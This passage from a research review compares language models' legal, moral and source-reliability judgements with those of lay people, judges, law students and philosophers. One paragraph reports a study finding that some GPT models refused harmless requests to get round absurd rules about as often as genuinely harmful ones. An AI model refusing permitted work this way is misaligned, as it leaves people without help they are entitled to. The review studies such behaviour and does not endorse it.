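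Expert raters would be a more direct route. Companies hire lawyers and doctors to write and grade answers in their fields, and a lawyer will presumably mark down an answer that gets the legal doctrine wrong. Philosophers have written detailed marking criteria for moral dilemmas to test models, and Lazar thinks these could easily be used for training too. A model trained that way might resemble philosophers because they had marked its work, regardless of what it had learned about sources in pretraining.

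The third option is written principles. Claude 2.1, which Almeida and colleagues tested, had learned both from human ratings and by criticising and revising its own answers against a list of principles. Anthropic has since replaced the list with a long constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic puts ethical practice ahead of theorising and asks Claude to keep a strong default towards the basic values that most people share. This describes a sensible and decent person more than a moral philosopher. But the drafters are neither a sample of the public nor a panel of judges, and Claude has to interpret their general words in each new case.

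Teaching a model principles can change how it behaves in situations far from its training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. These experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show whether the models' judgements came to resemble those of lay people, experts or neither.

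Lazar describes a study in which he, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali asked models to help people get round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would harm nobody. For comparison, they also made requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Grok rarely refused either, while Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar blames the GPT models' refusals on OpenAI's written specification for how its models should behave. The companies' pretraining text presumably overlaps a great deal, so post-training is a plausible cause of such large differences. If he is right, models from different companies could differ in how closely they resemble experts on the same question.

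### A comparison with professional raters

The reliability of sources is the one subject on which researchers have compared models with both experts and lay people. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard is a company whose staff rate news sites against published standards.

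The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did less well on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models were also more likely to reject a reliable outlet if it leaned right. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so the models wrongly distrust respectable conservative papers too.

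In a second experiment, 50 Italian adults and agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash judged Italian outlets using the same procedure. They ranked criteria, read the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 outlets both groups could assess, the lay people's verdicts bore no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents identified all the outlets that NewsGuard rated unreliable but also rejected many that it rated reliable. Of all the outlets the lay people accepted, whether or not NewsGuard rated them reliable, the agents rejected 77%. The agents ranked openness about ownership among their top three criteria, much as professional fact-checkers would, whereas lay people often ranked it last and paid more attention to tone and writing.

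On this task, models resembled experts more than lay people, though imperfectly. Loru and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the models were judging in the way experts do. The models did almost as well when they saw only an outlet's web address. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. In the keywords they gave as reasons, the models associated "misinformation" and politicians' names with unreliable outlets and "local news" with reliable ones. Loru and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on word associations and remembered patterns. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes up some of these researchers' ideas and argues more generally that language models complete patterns and do not form beliefs.

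The evidence about word associations is indirect, because a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its verdict. The result with bare addresses suggests instead that the models had already learned the outlets' reputations. The expert hypothesis requires this at this stage, since a model can't favour trusted sources until it has learned which ones people trust. Relying on reputation is still a much worse way to assess a newspaper than reading it. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes similar built-in expectations about news outlets in models that process images as well as text. It treats agreement with a professional rating as agreement with one contested standard, not as proof that the model is right about an outlet.

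How a model reaches the expert's verdict matters more on new cases. A model that relies on reputation has no basis for rating a new outlet, and one that has memorised the textbook view of consent may misjudge a story that no textbook covers.

### Moral claims have no answer key

In the experiments on tags, the model could learn which source was reliable because other text showed which definitions were true. Similarly, if a website predicts that a bridge will open in May and every later report gives the opening date as June, a model can detect the mistake. But if a columnist writes that a white lie is harmless, no later event will show that she was wrong.

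Nobody seems to have tested whether a source that earns a model's trust on factual questions keeps it on moral ones, but Guan (2026) tested something close to this in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, using six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models read about two villagers who forecast the level of a river, one of whom had been right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Each villager then endorsed explanations of local events, such as that a fever came from the goat pens or from spirits at the burial ground. On a 0-to-100 scale of belief, five of the six models rated a natural explanation 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed it. For spiritual explanations, the gain was at most 6 points.

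This could be because the models found the spiritual explanations very implausible from the start, so Guan also told them that they lived in a village where spirits were real. The gap remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B. Moral claims differ from claims about spirits, and a good forecaster has no special reason to know about ghosts. But the results suggest that models don't automatically extend trust from a source's good factual record to questions of another kind, so a newspaper's accuracy about bridges might not make them trust its views on lying much more.

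Another of Guan's experiments suggests that models match speakers to subjects. People in 24 countries found vague New Age statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader (4.34 against 3.69 out of 7). Most of the models did the opposite, and tended to favour the scientist only when the statements used the vocabulary of physics. A model might likewise give more weight to a judge's view on a question about contracts. The right speaker on white lies is less clear, because priests, philosophers, parents and advice columnists all write about lying.

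Lazar asks why models learn to reason well about morals when their training text contains so much obviously bad moral reasoning. He thinks they clearly pick up some moral understanding in pretraining, but leaves open how much post-training adds and how much it only draws out. Source cues are one possible explanation, although style seems to favour educated writers in general. Krestnikov's results suggest another, which is that if people reason badly about morals in many unrelated ways, while good arguments resemble each other, training would slightly favour the good arguments. Popular mistakes that follow a pattern would survive, and these would separate lay people from experts.

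Lazar's question also assumes that models reason well, which depends on whose standard we use. Joshi and colleagues could define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept. That definition works for vaccines, but it gives no answer on questions that divide moral philosophers, and people dispute whether moral philosophers have any special authority even on the questions where they agree.

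Law is different because legal texts record corrections. When a higher court overturns a judgment, it says so in writing, and later judgments and textbooks follow the higher court. Giving the higher court's view more weight should therefore help a model predict legal text, and the model may learn to do so, much as Krasheninnikov's model learned to favour the reliable tag. If so, models' judgements should be closest to experts' on legal questions that the courts have settled, and any resemblance to moral philosophers' judgements should be weaker.

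## Models compared with judges, lawyers and law students

Several teams have given models cases that judges, lawyers or law students had already decided, and their conclusions are hard to reconcile. One study finds that models mostly judge as consumers do, another that they judge like law students, and a third that they are more rigid than both lay people and legal professionals.

### Carelessness, lies and a hidden fee

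Arbel compared models with consumers in a study of fees, and found five of eight models nearer to lay people and three nearer to legally trained respondents. In that study, and in two others on negligence and consent, he told the models to play ordinary people. One prompt asked the model to answer as Mary Alvarez, a married 61-year-old homeowner with a high-school education and an IQ of 102. He also ran the experiments without these personas, so we can see how much of the resemblance came from them.

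The negligence experiment, in which people and models both reacted to how common a precaution was, repeated one by Christopher Jaeger. It also varied whether the precaution was worth its cost, which is what law textbooks emphasise. According to a well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand, skipping it is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the loss the accident would cause. So someone who won't spend $50 to prevent a 1% risk of $10,000 in damage is negligent, however many other people skip the precaution too. Jaeger's participants cared much less about cost. The table shows how many points each factor added to ratings of negligence on a 21-point scale.

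| | Most people take the precaution | The precaution is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 (not significant) |
| Models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 |

Without personas, the models gave cost almost as much weight as common practice. With personas, they gave common practice about twice as much weight as cost, which is closer to the human pattern. Arbel suggests that models may have learned from legal sources that cost should matter, although people may also care about it slightly and Jaeger's study may have been too small to show this. If he is right about the legal sources, the models were closer to textbook law without personas and closer to the public with them, though no lawyers judged these stories.

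The consent experiment repeated one by Roseanna Sommers. A customer buys something only to earn reward points for a trip, and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the item is, calling it a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk lies that the purchase will earn points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they rated consent higher in that version (4.72 out of 7, against 3.68 when the lie was about the item). Legal doctrine suggests the reverse, because a lie that matters more should undermine consent more. Seven of the eight models also rated consent higher for the lie about points.

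Arbel counts this as a successful replication, but the size of the ratings suggests that the models and people differ. The models' average rating for consent was 2.42 for the lie about points and 2.08 for the lie about the item. For the lie about points, people's ratings were above the midpoint of the scale and the models' were far below it. If asked simply whether the customer had consented, people would lean towards yes and the models towards no, and "no" is also the standard view in law. Arbel speculates that post-training makes models cautious about consent.

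He also measured how much each model's effects in this experiment differed from people's. Grok-4-Fast was the closest, at 0.65 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the furthest, at 2.27. Mistral Medium, which had matched people best on negligence, differed by 1.05 points, and in the fee study it was one of the three models nearer to the legally trained respondents. So no model was reliably the most like lay people.

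In the fee study, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far the customer had consented to the fee, how fair it was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Arbel treated each set of three averages as a point in space and measured the straight-line distance from the model's point to each group's:

d = √[(c<sub>m</sub> − c<sub>g</sub>)² + (f<sub>m</sub> − f<sub>g</sub>)² + (e<sub>m</sub> − e<sub>g</sub>)²]

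Here c, f and e are the average ratings for consent, fairness and enforcement, m is the model and g is the human group. All eight models rated enforcement highest and fairness lowest. But lay people and the legally trained respondents did too, so the order doesn't help to tell which group the models resemble.

The individual questions are more useful. Lay people and the legally trained differed reliably on two of them, enforcement and consent. The models' average was close to lay people's on enforcement and about midway between the two groups on consent. On fairness, the models' average was lower than lay people's, but the two human groups didn't differ reliably, so that question can't show which group the models resemble more.

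Personas brought the average model about 0.3 points closer to lay people on each question, and six of the eight models moved closer overall. The models' distance from the legally trained respondents didn't reliably change.

### A war-crimes appeal

In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The judges had to decide whether the prosecution needed to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes. Some judges received a precedent that did not require this proof, so the conviction could stand, while the rest received one that required it, which favoured reversing the conviction.

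The researchers also varied the defendant. One was a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, and the other was a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. These differences shouldn't affect whether he was guilty, though a judge might treat remorse as a clue to what he intended at the time.

A formalist judge decides by the rule or precedent alone, leaving aside sympathy and fairness. Legal realists hold that sympathy, morality and policy also influence real judges' decisions. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students, who were more formalist than the judges. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then gave each of the case's four versions to GPT-4o 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

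| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |

Most of the difference between GPT-4o and the judges comes from the second row, where the precedent supported convicting a man the judges were inclined to pity. In the other three rows, the gap is 16 points or less. Each row's percentage for the judges is based on only about eight people. Overall, the judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent supported reversing it (86%) than when it supported upholding it (65%), which may be due to chance in such a small sample.

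Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o's rate differed from the students' by 11 percentage points and from the judges' by 21. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, like the students. It was at most a mild one, because when the precedent favoured reversal, it still upheld the conviction in 76% of runs, compared with 60% of students. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so upholding the conviction wasn't an error. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o leaned towards upholding it because appeal courts usually uphold the decisions they review.

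GPT-4o's written reasons were less like the students'. It cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 63% for students and 61% for judges. Policy considerations appeared in 63% of the students' explanations, 16% of the judges' and none of GPT-4o's.

Nobody mentioned sympathy, although it apparently influenced the judges. Posner and Saran think this omission may explain why GPT-4o ignored sympathy even when told to consider it. Published opinions give what they call the "official story", in which judges simply apply the law. A model that learned from those opinions would learn how judges justify their decisions, which may differ from how they reach them.

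The researchers then tested six more models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout). All but GPT-4.1 were closer to the students than to the judges, but the models behaved quite differently from each other. Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the students' by 33 points on average, three times as much as GPT-4o's did, and from the judges' by about 60. Someone who followed the precedent every time would differ from the students by about 35 points and from the judges by 58, so Gemini 3 Pro must have followed it almost every time. It was therefore much more formalist than either group, even though it was closer to the students.

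GPT-4.1 came within 7 points of the judges at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, it upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal. Sympathy also influenced GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 1 and Llama 4 Scout at both temperatures.

Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the subtle signs of sympathy because it worked partly from summaries, whereas some of the newer models could read the whole case file. But by their own description, those signs appeared in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o read in full. It relied on summaries only for the trial judgment and the precedent.

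### A cap on damages

Critics objected that a war-crimes appeal is nothing like a judge's normal work. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had already given 61 US federal judges a more ordinary case. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law (as it then stood) caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

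In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, where a firm rule requires it to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it sits in South Dakota, where a looser standard tells judges to work out which state has the closest ties to the dispute and to use that state's law. The researchers took this to be the state where both people lived at the time. The versions also differ in where the accident happened and in whether the woman or the driver deserves more sympathy.

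Of the judges, 52% followed the law as the researchers defined it. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same materials 200 times in 2025, and it followed the law every time. The table shows the share of judges who followed the law in each version.

| Court | What the law required | Woman more sympathetic | Driver more sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | No cap | 100% | 75% |
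| Wyoming | Cap | 33% | 100% |
| South Dakota | No cap | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota | Cap | 18% | 33% |

(The groups differed in size, so these figures don't average to 52%.)

Many of the judges seem to have been avoiding the cap rather than choosing at random, even though their overall rate was 52%. Only 31% of them applied the cap, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that judges found it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. The judges also avoided the cap more often under South Dakota's standard, which gave them more discretion.

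These departures were probably not all errors. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, including the place of the injury, and Posner and Saran think it allows a court to apply the law of a state other than the parties' shared home state. One judge applied Kansas law because the car hire, the accident and the medical treatment had all taken place there, which seems a defensible reading. If so, the real gap between the judges and GPT-5 is smaller than 48 points. Other judges may have made mistakes, such as misidentifying the state where the woman lived.

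Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. GPT-4.1 followed the law in 50% of runs, close to the judges' 52%, but it always followed South Dakota's standard and never Wyoming's rule, apparently because it applied the law of the shared home state regardless of which court was hearing the case. The judges did better under Wyoming's rule.

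GPT-4o and the two Llama models showed some of the judges' reluctance to apply the cap, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed none, so the strongest models were the least like judges in this case. No lay people or law students decided the case, so the experiment can't show whether the models resembled either group.

### Law or justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. Their six vignette experiments covered about 50,000 decisions in cases where a legal rule conflicts with what seems just in the circumstances.

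People balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they ignored the legal rules. Having to give reasons or receiving precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. The models' answers also varied far less than people's.

This is the clearest legal evidence so far for the sui generis hypothesis, because the models were more rigid than both human groups on the same cases. They did not always rigidly favour the law, however. When asked to do justice, they gave the rules almost no weight, whereas a formalist judge would presumably still give them some.

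Without a clear instruction to choose one or the other, a model may still favour the rules. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes a related experiment on contracts in which one side faces genuine hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights and even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

Newer models have replaced all of these. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark from October, scores models on whether they avoid both applying rules too rigidly and using discretion without a legal basis.

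| Model | Balanced | Too rigid | Ungrounded discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 20% | 45% |

The three commercial models rarely went wrong, and when they did they were more often too rigid than too free. The two open models more often erred by being too free. This suggests that rigidity is less of a limitation in 2026 models than in GPT-4o. But the benchmark measures agreement with its own definition of a balanced judgement, and a panel of judges might score badly on it too.

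### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Arbel mostly asked for an ordinary person's view of blame, consent and fairness. Posner and Saran supplied statutes, precedents and briefs, and asked for a ruling. Katz and Zamir found that models switch from one consideration to the other when the instruction changes, so the same model could easily look like a consumer in one study and a formalist in the next. GPT-5 is nearly an example. Its chat version was one of the five models closer to lay people on the hidden fee, and GPT-5 followed the law in every run of the car accident case.

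This can't be the whole explanation, because Arbel also asked a legal question: whether a court would enforce the fee. The models' answers matched those of lay people, who are more likely than legally trained respondents to expect courts to enforce such terms. The personas seem to explain little of this, since they changed the average rating by only about 0.3 points, although a persona such as Mary Alvarez would be unlikely to know how courts treat fine print. The lack of statutes or precedents in the fee story may matter more. Models apply the relevant law when the prompt includes it, but may otherwise fall back on what most people assume.

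Posner and Saran told their models to act as judges, but most still didn't decide as judges do, which suggests that personas don't work well. Models also differ in how they play a lawyer. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked models whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable deal comes along and the other side would be fully compensated. The share of answers in favour of breaking it ranged from 3.9% to 100% across models. Telling the models to act as an attorney made some model families more likely to recommend breaking the contract and others less likely.

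The definition of "experts" also varies between studies. Arbel's legally trained respondents came from Harvard and Yale law schools and were not necessarily practising lawyers. Katz and Zamir combined judges with other legal professionals. In the war-crimes case, GPT-4o's judgements were fairly close to those of one group with legal training and far from those of another, so whether it judged "like an expert" depends on whether second- or third-year students count as experts.

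In Kahan's study of politics and statutes, law students were nearly as biased as the public, while judges and lawyers were not, which suggests that students judge more like lay people than like experts. GPT-4o's resemblance to students in the war-crimes appeal still doesn't show that it judges like lay people, because no lay people decided that case. They might have followed the precedent like the students, pitied the defendant like the judges, or done something else. Giving the case to a few hundred members of the public would be an inexpensive way to find out.

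### Explaining the law and deciding cases

By one measure, models are already better than many legal experts. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, had sixteen US professors of contract law write the kind of questions students ask in office hours. The professors answered 40 of these between them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool with access to the course textbook, answered the same 40. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather give to a student.

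In 2,918 comparisons, the professors preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time. Every professor preferred them at least 56% of the time. The professors flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as likely to harm a student's learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers and almost 40% of the worst-performing professor's.

Longer answers tended to win, but the content of the models' answers probably helped too. When Salinas and colleagues predicted the winners from stylistic features such as length, structure and tone, the models won more often than predicted. The professors also agreed with each other more than they would have if each had followed only personal taste, which suggests that the models were meeting a standard the profession shares.

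None of this shows that models decide cases as legal experts do. Salinas and colleagues point out that two answers with opposite conclusions can both be good if the reasoning is sound. A model could therefore win every comparison while reaching verdicts that most of the professors would reject. A 75% win rate is also evidence that the models differ from the professors, whereas the expert hypothesis is that models resemble experts.

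In the war-crimes study, Posner and Saran considered GPT-4o's explanations about as clear and sophisticated as the judges', but its rulings were closer to the students'. The judges had only an hour for the whole task, and three of the 31 wrote reasons that contradicted their own rulings, which GPT-4o never did.

Sentencing provides better evidence that models can resemble judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This is easier than it sounds, because judges often differ from their own average. If three judges give two, four and nine years for the same crime, their average is five and they miss it by 2.7 years on average. A model that gives six years misses by only one. The result still suggests that the models can predict fairly well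 what a typical judge would do when the law leaves a range of sentences open. It doesn't show whether lay people would have come just as close, though Loru and colleagues' study of news outlets suggests they might not have.

### Whether formalism is a fault

Eric Posner thinks the resemblance to students counts against the models. In a lecture in April 2026, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" *Judge AI* argues at more length that if models are better than judges because they follow precedent more closely, students must be better than judges too, which hardly anyone believes.

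The argument is weaker than it looks, because students could be worse judges overall and still be right to ignore whether a defendant is likeable. Similarly, medical students may wash their hands more carefully than experienced surgeons do, but that wouldn't make careful washing a mistake. To show that formalism is a fault, one would have to show that the judges made better decisions when they departed from the law.

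Formalism isn't always a sign of inexperience either. Trained lawyers in 15 countries relied on the wording of rules more than lay people did. In the hidden-fee case, however, lay people thought the contract more binding. In the war-crimes case, the students followed the precedent but the judges did not. Training may at first make people follow rules more closely, and long experience as a judge may then make them less strict. This is only a guess, because the studies used different tasks and different people.

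The best case for formalism in *Judge AI* concerns bail decisions. New York law tells judges to consider only whether a defendant is likely to flee, but many also consider how serious the charge is. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) built a statistical model that predicted the risk of flight better than judges did. They estimated that using it could cut the jail population by 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges who considered more than flight risk therefore kept people in jail for no apparent benefit.

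Posner and Saran reply that the law rarely depends on a single measurable factor. Legislators can't foresee every case, and judges who bend a rule may prevent an absurd or cruel result and so preserve public confidence in the courts. Some realists would defend the bail judges because they consider adapting statutes to real disputes part of a judge's job.

This defence fits one of the two experiments with federal judges better than the other. Avoiding the cap looks like a moral judgement that a badly injured person should receive full compensation, whoever she is. Many people would accept that reason even if they thought the judge should have applied the law. Sparing a war criminal because he later seemed sorry is harder to defend, since the question was whether he was guilty, not how long he should spend in prison. A model that was unaffected by sympathy but sometimes declined to apply an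 unjust rule might be better than either the judges or GPT-5. GPT-4o was something like this in the accident case, where it followed the law 90% of the time but showed some tendency to avoid the cap.

Following a rule perfectly is also less valuable when the rule is unclear. GPT-5 always read South Dakota's standard as requiring the law of the shared home state, although Posner and Saran think it can be read in other ways. A formalist needs a text with a stable meaning, but *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that models' interpretations of legal text are unstable and often differ from people's.

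The judges in the war-crimes study seem to have responded to sympathy, but their opinions never mentioned it. Making models more like judges could therefore give the losing side a well-written opinion that leaves out the real reason for the ruling. Posner and Saran doubt that any democracy would accept such a model as a judge. People do accept such opinions from human judges, perhaps because they can argue with them, appeal to other judges or, in some places, vote them out.

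Researchers could probably test part of this dispute by removing the names from rulings by judges, students and models and asking experienced judges which ruling they would rather have issued, much as the professors chose between explanations. The comparison would have to cover the outcomes as well as the prose, because a polished opinion can make a bad ruling look reasonable. If the judges preferred the rulings that followed the precedent, it would be hard to argue that formalism is a student's mistake.

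## Models compared with moral philosophers and ethicists

When researchers call a model's moral judgement expert-level, they may mean that people rate its advice as highly as an expert's, that its verdicts match experts' verdicts, or that its reasoning meets experts' standards. Any one of these could be true without the others, since a fluent writer can give popular advice that no ethicist would endorse, and two philosophers can reason equally well and reach opposite conclusions. The expert hypothesis is mainly about verdicts, but much of the evidence on philosophers and ethicists concerns advice and reasoning.

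### Advice that people rate highly

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his answers with GPT-4o's by asking 900 Americans to rate advice on 50 dilemmas, without telling them that a model had written some of it. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

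Lay people rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct than Appiah's, but this may not show that GPT-4o has an ethicist's judgement, because the raters may simply have agreed with its advice. If experts and lay people judge a dilemma differently, lay raters should give the expert lower ratings. GPT-4o's higher ratings could therefore mean that its views are closer to the public's than Appiah's are.

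As with the judges' sentences, a model that gives the average opinion has an advantage over any individual. Suppose people's opinions on a dilemma, put on a numerical scale, have a variance of σ². The average squared gap between two people picked at random is 2σ², but between one person and the group's mean it is only σ². A model that always gave the mean lay opinion would therefore agree with raters more closely than other people do, even without any expertise. In a companion study with 501 Americans, raters agreed with GPT-3.5-turbo's moral assessments more often than with other people's. This result fits the lay hypothesis at least as well as the expert one.

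GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its lead. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that someone who reads a dilemma and its answer quickly may have trouble accepting a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought. He saw no reason to trust the average verdict of casual raters over Appiah's.

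One remedy is to ask experts, as Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) did in a pilot study reported in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They collected the data in autumn 2023, using GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that the same column had published after the model's release. The advice was rated by 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 17 experts (academics and members of the clergy), none of whom knew which advice came from GPT-4.

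Some raters saw one piece of advice at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's (d = 0.08), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48, which rules out all but a small advantage for Appiah. Other raters saw both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one. They picked GPT-4's 57% of the time overall (59.6% in the online sample, 55.5% among the experts and 51.3% among the business students).

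Only 11 experts took part in that comparison. The confidence interval for their odds of choosing GPT-4 runs from 0.51 to 3.00, so the true rate at which experts prefer it could be from about 34% to 75%. Meincke and colleagues had shown GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would copy his style. This made the comparison a fairer test of content, but GPT-4 was then partly imitating an expert and not giving the advice it would give an ordinary user.

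Their main experiment, with 642 people recruited online, shows how much such preferences depend on things other than the advice. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% said they would rather have it from a human expert than from an AI. Among those who read both answers with the authors' names attached, 53.2% preferred the human's. When the researchers removed the names, 46.3% did.

The experts' ratings are better evidence than the public's, but they are still ratings of usefulness. An ethicist may find an answer useful because it raises the right issues, even if she would have given the opposite advice. A more direct test of the expert hypothesis would be to count how often GPT-4 and Appiah recommended the same thing, particularly in dilemmas where most readers would have disagreed with him.

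### What philosophers believe

The best record of philosophers' views to compare with models' verdicts is the 2020 PhilPapers survey. The organisers invited 7,685 academic philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. Each answered between 50 and 100 questions, saying which views they accepted or leaned towards. They could also endorse several views or give their own answer. The table shows some of the moral questions, and the percentages exclude people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue.

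| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Should one switch a trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead of five? | Yes (63.4%) | No (13.3%) |
| Should one push a man off a footbridge to save the five? | No (56.0%) | Yes (22.0%) |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No (75.1%) | Yes (17.7%) |
| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | Both (48.0%) | Animal products only (26.5%), neither (18.4%) |
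| Which general theory of ethics is best? | Virtue ethics (37.0%) | Deontology (32.1%), consequentialism (30.6%) |
| Which normative concept is most fundamental? | Value (37.4%) | Reasons (25.4%), ought (14.2%), fit (7.3%) |

(Virtue ethics starts from good character, deontology from duties and rights, and consequentialism from the outcomes of actions.)

Most of these questions have no single expert answer for a model to match, and simple agreement rates can hide this. A model that always chose to switch the trolley would agree with 63% of philosophers, whereas two philosophers picked at random would agree with each other at most 47% of the time (0.634² + 0.133² + 0.234²). Most lay people would switch the trolley too, so the model's answer also wouldn't be evidence against its resembling lay people.

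### Giving models the survey

Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that David Freeborn, a philosopher at the university's London campus, gave the survey to a range of recent models. Most of them often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised him, because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as having quite different outlooks.

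That much agreement would be unlikely if each model had picked up the views of a randomly chosen philosopher. If philosophers were evenly split on a question with two answers, five such models would all agree only one time in sixteen. The models presumably agree because they learned from similar text and went through similar post-training.

They could also have agreed because each gave the philosophers' most popular answer. An informal test, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, put the questions to five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of them said that it would switch the trolley, that truth is correspondence with the facts, that vagueness comes from language, that the present moment is not special, and that zombies (beings physically like us but without consciousness) are conceivable but impossible. These were all the philosophers' most popular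 answers. If models usually answer this way, that gives some support to the expert hypothesis, because lay people have no settled view on most of these questions. But the survey's results are freely available online, so a model could have learned the popular answers from them.

Freeborn also found that models depart from philosophers' most popular answer on some questions. They favoured reasons over value as the most fundamental normative concept, although more philosophers choose value. They also favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. This is a small departure, because about 45% of philosophers hold one of those two views and 48% think eating meat is permissible. Far fewer members of the general public are vegetarian, though some who eat meat may think it wrong, so the models are probably closer to philosophers than to lay people on this question.

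Groups other than philosophers might also explain this answer. Freeborn noticed that the models' views resemble the clusters of belief common among "Bayesian rationalists", who try to reason by the rules of probability, and effective altruists (EAs), who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Another informal check, *The AIs seem like EAs*, asked models where they would give money if they had some, and found their answers "highly EA-coded". Effective altruists are neither a cross-section of the public nor a panel of ethicists, though some are philosophers. If they turned out to be the closest human match, the models' pattern of judgements would not be unique to models, since they would share it with a small group of people who write a great deal online.

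The models don't agree on everything. In a comment on *LLMs' views on philosophy 2026* (2026), a reader recalls pasting replies back and forth between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 defended moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and Claude argued against it, until one of them conceded. One conversation proves little, but it illustrates Freeborn's warning that models may be playing a role and change their answers under pressure. He prefers to call the answers "expressed philosophical stances" rather than beliefs.

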